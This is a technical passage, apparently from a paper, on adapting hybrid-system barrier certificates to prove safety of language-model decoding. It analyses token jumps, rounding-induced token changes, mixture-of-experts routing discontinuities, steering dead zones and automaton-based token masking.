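Their main theorem requires the flow inequality only where $B_l = 0$, and allows the rate of change to be zero there. Taken literally, this is too weak to prove safety. For a system that moves along $x$ with velocity 1, the function $-x^3$ meets every condition for the starting state $-1$ and the unsafe state $1$, although the system moves from $-1$ to $1$. Ratschan (2018), in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, avoids the problem by requiring $B$ to increase strictly wherever it is zero.

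Prajna and Jadbabaie also wanted a computer to find the certificate. The implication above makes this difficult, because two functions can each satisfy it when their average does not. They therefore give a stronger version, in which the flow inequality holds everywhere in a location and the transition condition becomes

$$B_l(x) \ge \sigma\, B_{l'}(x')$$

for a constant $\sigma \ge 0$ chosen in advance, possibly a different one for each pair of locations. The average of two solutions is then again a solution. Sets with this property are convex, and efficient search methods exist for them. With $\sigma = 1$, the value of $B$ must not fall at a jump. With $\sigma = 0$, the state after the jump must be safe whatever the state before it was.

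*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* later extended this line of work to random systems, with upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Maghenem and Sanfelice extended barrier certificates from automata to hybrid inclusions, the general form above. Their theorem also allows $K$ to be the set where several functions are all nonnegative. The flow and jump conditions may use different functions, provided that both define the same $K$. For decoding, one could choose a function that is convenient inside the forward pass and another for comparing tokens.

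*Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) allows barrier functions to have kinks and states to lie on curved spaces. Kinks arise naturally in text generation. Greedy decoding picks a token if its logit is at least as high as every other logit, so a token cell in GPT-2-small is the set where 50,256 logit gaps are nonnegative (apart from ties). A single function, the smallest of these gaps, can describe the cell, but this function has a kink wherever the strongest competing token changes.

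The jump condition that Jirwankar and colleagues state requires that, if a function is nonnegative at a state $x$, its lowest value over $G(x)$ is also nonnegative. Their proof uses this only at states where all the functions are nonnegative, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be.

They also treat systems with a controller. In their example, a pendulum hits a wall, and its total energy must stay between two limits. The controller applies a force during the swing and chooses the coefficient of restitution $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, at the impact. An impact multiplies the kinetic energy by $\lambda^2$, so a pendulum close to the lower limit needs a $\lambda$ close to 1. In general, every state in the jump set must have at least one input for which all outcomes are safe. A method that corrects only a language model's activations has an input during the flow but none at the jump,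 so the jump condition must hold with the decoder unchanged.

### Resetting to the same point

*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens to the convex conditions when a jump always resets the system to one fixed point, as each token does in the two-token example.

In Kong and colleagues' example, there are two locations, and the transition from the second to the first always sets the state to $x_r$. Suppose that $B$ never falls during the flow and that $\sigma = 1$, so that $B$ never falls at a jump either. They argue that $B$ must then be higher at the second arrival in $x_r$ than at the first, which is impossible because both arrivals are at the same state and location. They conclude that no certificate of this type exists, whatever the unsafe set is.

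The argument proves less than they claim. The inequalities prevent $B$ from falling but do not force it to rise, so they imply only that $B$ is constant along every run from $x_r$ back to $x_r$. This is still a severe restriction, since few simple functions stay constant along a complicated flow. The argument also depends on the choice $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 0$ for the reset, the condition only requires $B(x_r) \ge 0$ and no longer compares the values of $B$ before and after the jump. Kong and colleagues recommend $\sigma = 0$ for any jump whose outcome does not depend on the previous state.

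Their other remedy is to relax the flow condition to

$$\dot B \ge -aB$$

for a constant $a > 0$. Inside the safe set $B$ may now fall, but no faster than exponentially, so it never crosses zero. The inequality is still linear in $B$, which keeps the set of certificates convex. In a test on a system with two variables, Kong and colleagues searched for polynomial certificates of every degree from 2 to 10. The older condition produced one only at degree 4, whereas the relaxed condition did so at all nine degrees. They also verified a bound for a hybrid system with three variables and two locations for which the older method found no certificate.

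The contradiction only partly applies to decoding. A token's embedding recurs whenever the token does, but the context has usually grown by then. The full state after a jump, $(s \circ w, E(s \circ w), 0)$, is therefore new each time, and a function of the full state can keep rising.

The restriction does apply in two situations. The first is when the safety function depends only on the newest token's row. In models that encode positions by rotating the keys, this row starts out identical every time the same token appears. In GPT-2-small, the position vector makes the row differ until the window is full, after which the newest token always occupies the last position. The second is greedy decoding with a fixed window, where entire contexts eventually recur, so any function that never decreases along the flow or at a jump must be constant around the loop.

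### The two conditions for decoding

In the decoding model, the safety function can depend on the context, the hidden state and the depth. The flow condition for $B(s, h, \tau)$ is

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial \tau} + \langle \nabla_h B,\ f(\tau, h) \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{just outside the safe set, for } \tau < L.$$

The flow condition has the same form as for any other differential equation. The context is constant during a pass, so it contributes nothing to the certificate's rate of change. At $\tau = L$ there is no admissible velocity, so the flow condition requires nothing. The domain condition always holds, because every jump leads to depth 0, which belongs to the flow set.

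For the jump condition, let $b(s) = B(s, E(s), 0)$ be the value of the safety function at the start of the pass on the string $s$. Then

$$b(s \circ w) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } (s, h) \text{ with } B(s, h, L) \ge 0 \text{ and all } w \in W(h),$$

where $W(h)$ is again the set of tokens that the decoder may pick. Call a token bad after $s$ if $b(s \circ w)$ is negative, and good otherwise. The jump condition holds exactly when no safe final hidden state allows the decoder to pick a bad token. What this requires depends on the decoding rule:

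| Decoding rule | Requirement at every safe final hidden state |
|---|---|
| Greedy | The token with the highest logit is good |
| Top-k | All $k$ tokens with the highest logits are good |
| Nucleus | Every token in the smallest group reaching the threshold is good |
| Plain sampling | Every token in the vocabulary is good |

Under plain sampling, a single bad token rules out every final hidden state for that context, however improbable the token is. Chai and Sanfelice use the same kind of worst-case condition for systems with disturbances, requiring the jump map to lead into the safe set regardless of the disturbance. Here the disturbance corresponds to the decoder's choice among the allowed tokens. Probabilistic certificates weaken the worst-case condition by bounding the chance of a bad token instead.

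The safe final states link the flow within one pass to the token choice at its end. If some of these states lie in the token cell of a bad token, the designer has to remove them from the safe set. No remaining safe state may flow to a removed one, so the designer also has to remove the states that lead there, layer by layer back to the embeddings. The safe set therefore generally differs at every depth. A related problem arises in certifying systems that switch at set times. In *Safety verification of state/time-driven hybrid systems using barrier certificates*, Wang, Liu and colleagues treat such systems separately from those that switch according to their state.

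### A certificate for the two-token example

In the two-token example, a pass that ends at 0.7 or above produces token A and restarts the state at 2, while any other pass produces token B and restarts it at −2. The obvious candidate certificate is $B(x) = x + 1$, the function that defines the example's safe set. Just outside this set, $x$ is slightly below −1 and its velocity $-x$ is positive, so $B$ rises and the flow condition holds. But a pass that ends at 0.5, where $B = 1.5$, produces token B, and the state jumps to −2, where $B = -1$. The same jump out of the safe set happens from every final state between −1 and 0.7, so the jump condition fails. Because that condition is necessary, no other function that defines the same safe set can be a certificate either.

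A guarantee that covers only the continuous motion would not reveal this problem. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a continuous-time transformer model, where a correction keeps a toxicity score a fixed distance below its threshold. The paper makes no claim about deployed language models.

The run that starts from 2 and repeats A is nevertheless safe, and a certificate for it exists. The certificate has to describe a smaller set that contains the starting state, and its function has to depend on depth. If the set were the same at every depth, it would have to contain $2/e \approx 0.736$, where the pass from 2 ends, and so would also contain 0.736 at depth 0. A pass that starts there ends at 0.271, so the decoder picks token B and the state jumps to −2.

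The following function does depend on depth:

$$W(x, \tau) = x\, e^{\tau - 1} - 0.7.$$

(This $W$ is a function of the state and is unrelated to the token set $W(h)$.) The term $x\,e^{\tau-1}$ is the value that the hidden state will have at the end of the pass if it is at $x$ now. $W$ is therefore the predicted distance from the token threshold. It satisfies all the requirements:

- **Flow.** The prediction does not change as the pass goes on. In symbols, $dW/d\tau = x\,e^{\tau-1} - x\,e^{\tau-1} = 0$.
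- **Jump.** At depth 1, $W = x - 0.7$. If this is zero or positive, greedy decoding picks A, and the next pass starts from 2 with $W = 2/e - 0.7 \approx 0.0358$.
- **Start and safety.** The first pass also starts from 2, with the same positive value. And $W \ge 0$ implies $x \ge 0.7$, which is far above −1.

The trajectory therefore stays in the set where $W \ge 0$ forever. The lower edge of this set moves with depth, and the trajectory stays just above it:

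| Depth $\tau$ | Lowest $x$ with $W \ge 0$ | Trajectory from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.903 | 2.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.482 | 1.558 |
| 0.5 | 1.154 | 1.213 |
| 0.75 | 0.899 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.736 |

The last row of the middle column is the edge of A's token cell. The rows above it show where a state has to be at earlier depths to end up in that cell, so the certificate is the token cell carried backwards through the pass.

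$W$ also stays constant from one A to the next, as must any function that never falls along a loop through a fixed reset point. However, $W$ does not satisfy the convex version of the jump condition. A pass that ends just below 0.7 has $W$ just below zero, and the jump to −2 lowers $W$ to −1.436. No constant $\sigma$ makes $\sigma$ times the value before the jump at most −1.436 for all such passes. If 0.72 replaces 0.7 in the formula for $W$, all the inequalities hold with $\sigma = 0$ for jumps that pick A and $\sigma = 73$ for jumps that pick B. A convex search could find this modified certificate, but its value after each A is 0.0158 instead of 0.0358.

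The method also works without the differential equation. If the pass consists of $N$ layers that each subtract $x/N$, the corresponding function after $\ell$ layers is

$$W_N(x, \ell) = x\,(1 - 1/N)^{N-\ell} - 0.7.$$

It is constant from layer to layer, and after each A it equals $2(1-1/N)^N - 0.7$. For $N = 11$ layers this is 0.0010, so the certificate holds. For $N = 10$ it is −0.0026 and the starting state lies outside the set. This is correct, because the ten-layer network does pick token B. This certificate needs no separate bound on the error of the continuous approximation.

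### Why the certificate is hard to compute for a real model

The same construction applies to a transformer. Let $\Phi_\tau(s, h)$ be the final hidden state of a pass on the string $s$ that is at $h$ at depth $\tau$. Let $g_s$ be a function that is nonnegative exactly at those final hidden states where the decoder can pick only good tokens. Then

$$B(s, h, \tau) = g_s(\Phi_\tau(s, h))$$

is constant during each pass, as $W$ was. Evaluating it at a single hidden state is cheap, because this takes only a run through the remaining layers.

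However, the definition is circular. Whether a token is good after $s$ depends on the sign of $b$ at the longer string, which depends on the tokens that are good after that string, and so on. In the two-token example, this chain returns to its starting point after one step because every A leads back to the same state. In a transformer, every A leads to a longer context, and the next pass can end in a different cell. Completing the certificate requires a set of strings that is closed under decoding and has a description short enough to work with.

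The sets of hidden states also become more complicated further back in the pass. At the end of the pass, each logit gap is a linear function of the normalized final row, so the token cell has flat boundaries. Tracing the cell back through each layer's attention, normalization and feed-forward network bends these boundaries. Attention also mixes the rows, so the last token's cell becomes a condition on the rows of all the earlier tokens as well. In the example, the factor $e^{\tau-1}$ describes the entire backward mapping, but no comparable formula is known for trained layers.

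One could look for an approximate certificate, such as a polynomial whose safe set fits inside the true one. Prajna and Jadbabaie do this for systems with polynomial equations. They write the required inequalities as sum-of-squares conditions, which a solver can handle by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of state variables. But transformers have so many variables that a general quadratic polynomial has 296,065 coefficients for the 768 numbers in one GPT-2-small row, and about 309 billion for the 786,432 numbers in a full table. The exponentials in attention are also not polynomials, so one would first have to recast or approximate them.

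Checking a proposed certificate is easier than finding one, but Prajna and Jadbabaie describe even checking as hard. Ratschan notes that safety verification for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. When all the functions are polynomials, algorithms can in principle find a certificate's coefficients, but in practice they can handle only a few variables.

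Ratschan's method starts from simulations. It collects pairs of states where the system moves from the first to the second, and looks for a function whose value does not go from safe to unsafe on any pair. Among the functions that fit, it picks one as far as possible from violating any of the constraints. It then searches for a state where this candidate fails, simulates from there, adds the new pair and repeats. In his experiments the candidates that survived were always correct, but only a separate rigorous check can prove that a candidate is correct.

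For a transformer, the simulations are ordinary forward passes, so producing candidates this way is feasible. The rigorous check would have to cover every hidden state in the proposed safe set and every token the decoder may pick from each state. A candidate that passes any number of simulations can still fail at a final hidden state that none of them visited, if that state lies just across the edge of a token cell.

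## Where choosing a token defeats smooth arguments

Smooth safety arguments rely on nearby states having nearby futures. This is roughly true within a forward pass. When Jaca and colleagues slightly disturbed the input vectors of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the original one (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 is exact proportionality). Greedy decoding ends this proportionality because it returns the same token throughout a token cell and a different token just across the border.

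To measure how far a state is from that border, let $\hat h$ be the last row of the final hidden state after normalization, and let $u_w$ be the column for token $w$ in the matrix that produces the logits. Then $z_w = \langle u_w, \hat h\rangle$, and the cell of $w$ is

$$\{\hat h : \langle u_w - u_v,\ \hat h\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every other token } v\}.$$

Each competing token $v$ contributes one flat boundary, at distance $(z_w - z_v)/\lVert u_w - u_v\rVert$ from $\hat h$. A small logit gap therefore usually means the state is close to a boundary.

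Four common steps in smooth arguments fail at a token jump: predicting $B$ from its gradient, bounding the change in the output by the change in the input, steering with small corrections, and checking directions at the edge of a set. Each has at least a partial fix.

### Predicting B from its gradient

During a pass, the gradient of the safety function $B$ predicts the value of $B$ a moment later, so a controller can raise $B$ by pushing the state along the gradient. The value after the jump, $b(s \circ w)$, depends on the final hidden state only through the chosen token $w$ (leaving the cache aside). Neither the value of $B$ before the jump nor its gradient determines $b(s \circ w)$.

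In the two-token example with $B(x) = x + 1$, passes that end at 0.69 and 0.71 have the same gradient and almost the same value of $B$, 1.69 and 1.71. After the jump, the values are −1 and 3. The gradient happens to point toward the safe token here, because token A has the upper cell and also resets the state to the safe side. If token A reset the state to −2 and token B reset it to 2, pushing $x$ upwards would raise $B(x)$ until the end of the pass and then cause the unsafe jump.

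The effect of choosing one token over another depends on the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing some single tokens with a likely alternative significantly changes everything that follows, as when Billy wakes up in a "spaceship" instead of a "hotel", but that most replacements affect only the wording. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three such forks in solutions to math problems by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The experimenters weakened a direction in the model's internal vectors that favors frequent tokens. In one problem, the original model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then did not count the birthday host. The altered model wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and reached the correct answer. These cases are presented as illustrations, and the experimenters did not test whether the one token caused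 the difference.

The repair is to compute the value after the jump for every token that might be chosen, then use the results to set a condition on the logits before the jump that prevents any bad token from being chosen. The certificate $W$ for the two-token example has this form because it measures the predicted distance from the token threshold. The gradient of such a function is useful again because it points away from the bad token's cell. In a real model, identifying the bad tokens usually takes at least one more forward pass per candidate.

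### Bounding the change in the output

If the layers are Lipschitz, a pass multiplies any error in its starting state by at most a constant factor. No finite constant works for the token choice. In the two-token example, endpoints of 0.7 and $0.7 - \epsilon$ lead to starting states that are 4 apart, so the ratio of the distance between starting states to the distance between endpoints is $4/\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If both endpoints are inside the same cell, the ratio is zero. Sampling makes the token probabilities vary smoothly with the logits, but the sampled token still jumps.

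This changes what counts as a safety margin. Suppose a constant downward push $\epsilon$ disturbs the flow in the example, so that $dx/d\tau = -x - \epsilon$. A pass from 2 then ends at

$$x(1) = \frac{2}{e} - \epsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right).$$

Token A still wins if this is at least 0.7, which requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2/e - 0.7}{1 - 1/e} \approx 0.057.$$

With a push of 0.06 the pass ends at 0.698, the decoder picks B, and the next pass starts outside the safe set. Someone who looked only at the continuous motion would measure the distance to the unsafe boundary at $x = -1$ and allow errors almost fifty times as large:

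| Kind of error in a pass from 2 | Needed to reach $x = -1$ | Needed to reach the token border |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the endpoint | 1.736 | 0.036 |
| Constant push during the pass | 2.746 | 0.057 |
| Error in the starting state | 4.718 | 0.097 |

The limit of 0.057 also covers pushes that vary during the pass, because a constant push at full strength does the most damage. Errors too small to change the token don't build up from pass to pass, because the jump starts the next pass from exactly 2 whenever the decoder picks A.

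A Lipschitz bound can therefore still be used up to the border. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives a short proof for the selection of the $k$ highest scores from a list, and greedy decoding is the case $k = 1$. If every logit changes by less than half the gap between the winner and the runner-up, the difference between them changes by less than the whole gap, so the winner stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. If $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of $v$ and there are no ties, the winner $w$ loses if and only if some competitor $v$ satisfies

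$$\Delta z_v - \Delta z_w > z_w - z_v.$$

The half-gap rule is stricter than this condition, because an error that shifts both logits equally does not change their order. But applying either condition requires knowing the gap at the current state, and no architecture guarantees a minimum gap for all strings.

### Rounding errors that change greedy tokens

Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can be large enough to change which token is chosen. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms. On graphics processors, this order depends partly on how many requests are processed together, so the logits for a prompt can depend on the other prompts in the same batch.

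Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this changes the top token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions. The top token differed in 62 cases (0.19%), while a second run alone reproduced the first exactly. In all 62 cases the logit gap was below 0.05, and only 4.3% of the predictions had so small a gap. A separate comparison of number formats shows how strongly the effect depends on precision:

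| Format | Bits for the fractional digits | Smallest nonzero change in the gap | Changed tokens in 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

The two 16-bit formats are the most common for running language models. The effect of batching also depends on sequence length, which can mislead a tester. In BF16, batching changed the gap in more than half of the predictions at 256 tokens, but in none at 512.

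A rate below 1% per token is still high for a long answer, because one changed token alters the context for all later ones. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In BF16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve settings, and its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in FP32.

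In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, a logit gap of 0.125. In another run, a difference of two BF16 steps closed that gap. The probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model chose "have". The effect does not grow steadily with batch size. In a test of a single prompt on Qwen3-8B, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a batch of 8 changed the output from token 58 on, whereas batches of 32 and 128 left it unchanged. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens.

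Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, keeping the hardware and batch size fixed. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of the prompts led to different outputs. In TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 math problems. For 30 of these, the two leading logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the step where the outputs diverged, so the software's tie-breaking rule decided the token. At comparable steps in the prompts whose outputs did not differ, the median gap between the two leading logits was about 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in the layers was about the same in both groups, so the gap between the logits predicted a change of token much better than the size of the error did.

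Most token changes may not affect safety. On a set of programming problems, the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B produced the same text for only 26.2% of the problems, but their programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%. On math problems, the model's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet 19 of 100 answers switched between right and wrong. Average scores can hide the rare changes that lead to a bad token, and a certificate has to cover those changes.

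Engineers can reduce the number of changes by making the errors smaller. Du and colleagues recomputed the logits in FP32 whenever the gap was below 0.001. This raised the share of identical outputs on the math problems from 41% to 63%. Recomputing at every step gave only 60%, since it also altered logits at steps where the two formats had agreed. The benefit disappeared at a batch size of 8. Rounding the logits to a coarse grid, with a fixed rule for ties, had no effect because the grid has its own boundaries and the errors were larger than its spacing.

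The alternative is to widen the gaps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models with a penalty whenever the gap was smaller than twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured error. This reduced the number of changed tokens on math problems by 35% and the share of outputs with any change from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes occurred at the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125. The training made close decisions rarer but did not rule them out, so it does not guarantee the minimum gap that a proof would need.

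### Returning every tied token

Hybrid systems theory has a different repair for the break at a cell border: let the jump map return every token that ties for first place. Instead of a single winner, the set of possible tokens is then

$$\overline{W}(h) = \{\,w : z_w(h) = \max_v z_v(h)\,\}.$$

The purpose is to make the jump map outer semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of states approaches $x$, and possible outcomes from those states approach $y$, then $y$ must be a possible outcome from $x$. The original two-token example violates this because final states of 0.69, 0.699 and 0.6999 all lead to −2, but their limit, 0.7, leads only to 2. The repaired map allows both 2 and −2 at 0.7 and is unchanged everywhere else.

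With this property and a few standard conditions on the flow and on the sets $C$ and $D$, the robustness theorems in the hybrid framework of Goebel and colleagues apply. Roughly, over a limited stretch of hybrid time, every trajectory of a slightly disturbed system stays close to at least one trajectory of the undisturbed system. Two runs that start at the border may still pick different tokens and end up far apart, which is consistent with the theorem because the undisturbed model now allows both choices. The theorem gives no usable bound on the size of the disturbance, but for the run from 2, the calculation above gives 0.057.

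The jump condition is now stricter, because a good token may not tie with a bad one in a safe final state. The certificate $W$ violates it only at $x = 0.7$, which is in its safe set and can now lead to −2. Replacing 0.7 with 0.72 satisfies the condition but uses up 0.02 of the total margin of 0.036.

Ties are very rare in exact arithmetic, but they do occur in 16-bit arithmetic, as the 30 exact ties among 59 diverging prompts show. A practical certificate should also cover near-ties. If rounding can move each logit by at most $\eta$, the decoder may pick any token whose computed logit lies within $2\eta$ of the highest, so all of these tokens have to be good.

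Measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty indicate how often this would matter. In BF16, 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than 0.375. In their FP16 run on ordinary text, 17% of predictions had a gap below 0.25 and 32% had one below 0.5. If the gaps are distributed similarly in BF16, a certificate that allows for errors of 0.375 would have to certify at least two tokens as safe at between a sixth and a third of steps. Even this certificate would be a statistical statement about the hardware, because the 99.9th percentile is not an upper bound on the changes.

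### Mixture-of-experts models also jump inside the pass

Some transformers contain a similar discontinuity before the token choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. As *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes, the weights given to the experts vary smoothly while the selected set stays the same and may jump when the set changes.

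At a tie between experts $i$ and $j$, the usual softmax weighting would give both the same weight $g$. Crossing the border replaces one expert with the other, so the layer's update jumps by $g\,(E_i(h) - E_j(h))$, where $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the functions the two experts compute. The jump is small if their outputs are similar at that point or if $g$ is small. Unlike a token jump, which replaces the hidden state, this jump shifts it.

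Expert selection follows the same margin rule as token selection. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error in the state can leave the selection unchanged when the margin is large but switch experts when it is small. Experts can switch at many more points than tokens, however, because the router selects experts for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer.

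*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that a randomly diffusing state almost surely reaches one of these borders in finite time, even though the exact ties that form them have zero volume in the input space. The first tie it reaches is almost surely between just two experts. A forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so the theorem does not establish whether a switch happens within a pass.

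This means the velocity $f(\tau, h)$ is no longer Lipschitz in the hidden state, so checking a barrier certificate's flow condition only on the boundary of the safe set is generally not enough. At a tie, as at the depths where one layer ends and the next begins, the velocity must become a set that contains both updates and all their weighted averages. In a model where each layer is a discrete step, the set needs only the two updates, because the real router never averages them this way. In either case, a proof must cover both experts at every tie that a safe state can reach.

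### Small corrections that change no token

In control engineering, a dead zone is a range of inputs that produces no response. A stiff valve, for example, does not move until the force on it exceeds the friction. Greedy decoding creates a dead zone for any controller that adds corrections to hidden states, because a correction that keeps the final state in the same token cell does not change the next token.

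In the two-token system's bad loop, every pass starts from −2 and produces token B. If a controller adds a constant upward push $u$ to the velocity, the pass ends at $-2/e + u(1 - 1/e)$, which reaches 0.7 only when $u$ is at least 2.271. With a push of 1, the pass ends at −0.104, the decoder picks B again, and the jump back to −2 discards the pass's progress. Without the jumps, the same push would carry the state past 0.7 after 2.3 units of depth.

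Measurements on the hidden state can nevertheless make the controller appear to work. With a push of 1, the state enters the safe set at a depth of 0.405 instead of 0.693 and so spends more of each pass there, but the text is still BBBB. This is a particular problem for controllers based on barrier functions, which typically apply the smallest correction that satisfies an inequality on $B$. If the inequality does not account for the token border, that correction may well lie in the dead zone.

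The direct repair is to add the token border to the inequality. To replace a bad token $w$ with a good token $v$, the correction must move $\hat h$ by at least $(z_w - z_v)/\lVert u_w - u_v\rVert$, and $v$ must also have a higher logit than every other token. Alternatively, a controller can store past failures and push harder after each one. If it raises the push by 0.5 after every B in the example, the fifth pass uses a push of 2.5, ends at 0.845 and produces A. By then the system has already produced four bad tokens, which may be too many for the application.

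In a real transformer, the dead zone is exact only for corrections to the last row after the final layer. The effect of an earlier correction can persist in the cache even if the current token stays the same. Jaca and colleagues tracked this over many tokens by adding random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings and then decoding greedily. In about 90% of the pairs of runs they compared, both runs first produced identical tokens while the disturbance remained only in the internal vectors, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the runs diverged quickly.

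They tested the role of attention by limiting how many preceding tokens it could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, the runs separated almost immediately. With intermediate windows, the runs often never separated, because the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed. With long windows, the runs separated after a delay. Attention to stored entries therefore carries the hidden disturbance forward.

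The better-supported explanation of the separation is that a small disturbance lasts until the model faces a close choice between tokens. Jaca and colleagues instead interpret the separation as a sign of chaos, but they acknowledge that smooth exponential growth, the usual mark of chaos, fitted their data poorly, and their generation experiments covered only one small model. A controller's correction can last in the same way as a disturbance, so a correction that leaves the current token unchanged may still change a later token that nobody chose to change.

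### Starting states are isolated points

Proofs of forward invariance often check the direction in which the state moves. Chai and Sanfelice's conditions require the velocity at a state in the set to point into the set or along its edge. The formal tool is the tangent cone, which contains the directions in which one can move from a point and stay in the set to first order.

A safety proof needs to cover only the states from which a pass can start, but this test cannot distinguish safe states from unsafe ones when applied to that set, because every moving state fails it. The states in the set are isolated. In the two-token example, a pass that follows a jump starts from 2 or −2. In a transformer, a pass starts from the embedding table of some string, and there are finitely many such tables for strings up to a given length. At an isolated point, the tangent cone contains only the zero vector,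 because moving in any direction leaves the set immediately. The state at 2 moves with velocity −2, so it fails the test even though the run from 2 is safe. The state at −2 fails in the same way.

The derivative of $B$ at one embedding also gives no information about the next embedding, since the decoder moves between them without passing through the points in between. Each possible successor therefore needs a separate check that $b(s \circ w) \ge 0$. For GPT-2-small, this means at most 50,257 checks for one context, but about 2.5 billion for all its two-token continuations. Tangent conditions remain useful during the forward pass, provided the certified set has some thickness at every depth.

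Results on inputs between embeddings seem to offer a way around this. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista et al., 2025) tests six pretrained models on inputs that correspond to no string. Some experiments give tokens a fractional duration, which scales a token's weight in attention and shortens its share of the sequence. When Llama 3 was asked how many fruits a sentence with four copies of "apple" mentions, its top answer went from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1 as the four tokens were gradually shortened. Across 200 counting tasks, about 80% of which were usable with each model's vocabulary, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration had no effect. The ratio ranged from 1.85 for Mistral to 3.60 for Llama 2.

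Other experiments used vectors on the line between two embeddings. Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether apples are red, then gradually moved the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas". The model's probabilities shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether the input was a fruit stayed "yes" along the whole line.

Part of the smooth approach is still useful. A safety function can have meaningful values between token embeddings, so it makes sense to use gradients to search that space for dangerous inputs. A single certificate could also cover a region containing many token embeddings, replacing many separate checks. For inputs that need not match any text, such as trained prefix vectors, a certificate has to cover a continuous region.

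Marro and colleagues measured next-token predictions on inputs they had constructed, and did not feed intermediate vectors back through ordinary decoding. In the counting task, the probabilities changed gradually, but the top answer still switched from one number to another at particular durations. Greedy decoding would have turned each switch into a jump, so the gradual change in probabilities does not make the token jump smooth.

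A model can also behave differently at points between two embeddings than at either embedding. When asked for the most common color of a mixture of apples and bananas, Llama 3 answered "green" near the middle, but red and yellow at the two ends. The points between two safe embeddings may therefore be unsafe. A certificate for the whole region may fail because of a point that ordinary decoding never reaches, even when every token in the region is safe.

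## Random token choice: masks, probability bounds and search over strings

Plain sampling gives every token a nonzero chance at every step, and the spread of the logits limits how small that chance can be. If $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest logits after the string $s$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then each token $w$ satisfies

$$p(w \mid s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{V}\, e^{-(z_{\max}-z_{\min})/T} \;>\; 0.$$

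A forward-invariant set of strings that contains a prompt must therefore contain every continuation of that prompt up to the length limit. If the designer forbids even one text of permitted length, no prompt belongs to a forward-invariant safe set.

A designer can either remove tokens, which makes some continuations impossible, or settle for a bound on the probability of unsafe text.

### Masking tokens with an automaton

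A mask removes a token by setting its logit to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero. In constrained decoding, a finite automaton determines which tokens to mask. The automaton has finitely many states and reads a string one symbol at a time. When it is in an accepting state, the string so far is a complete and valid output.

A state of the automaton is live if some sequence of tokens leads from it to an accepting state. The decoder tracks the automaton's state alongside the context. It allows only tokens that lead to a live state, and the end marker only in an accepting state. If there is a length limit, the decoder must also check that the shortest route to an accepting state still fits within it.

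This gives a barrier certificate with little extra work. Let $b(s)$ be 1 if the automaton is in a live state after $s$, and −1 otherwise. Every token the mask allows satisfies the jump condition, whatever the final hidden state is. The flow condition holds automatically because $b$ does not depend on the hidden state. The certificate therefore holds for any weights, and a computer can find the live states by working backwards from the accepting ones.

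A decoder that checks only whether the next token fits the format can reach a prefix that it cannot complete. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, give an example in which two masks that are harmless separately produce such dead ends together. They had GPT-2 write a number between 0 and 1 as "0." followed by digits, and sampled only from the 200 most probable tokens. The format alone has no dead ends, since any string of digits may continue or stop. But after "0.7", for example, neither a digit nor the end marker was among GPT-2's top 200 tokens, so the two masks left no token to choose. The probability of hitting a dead end was about 43%.

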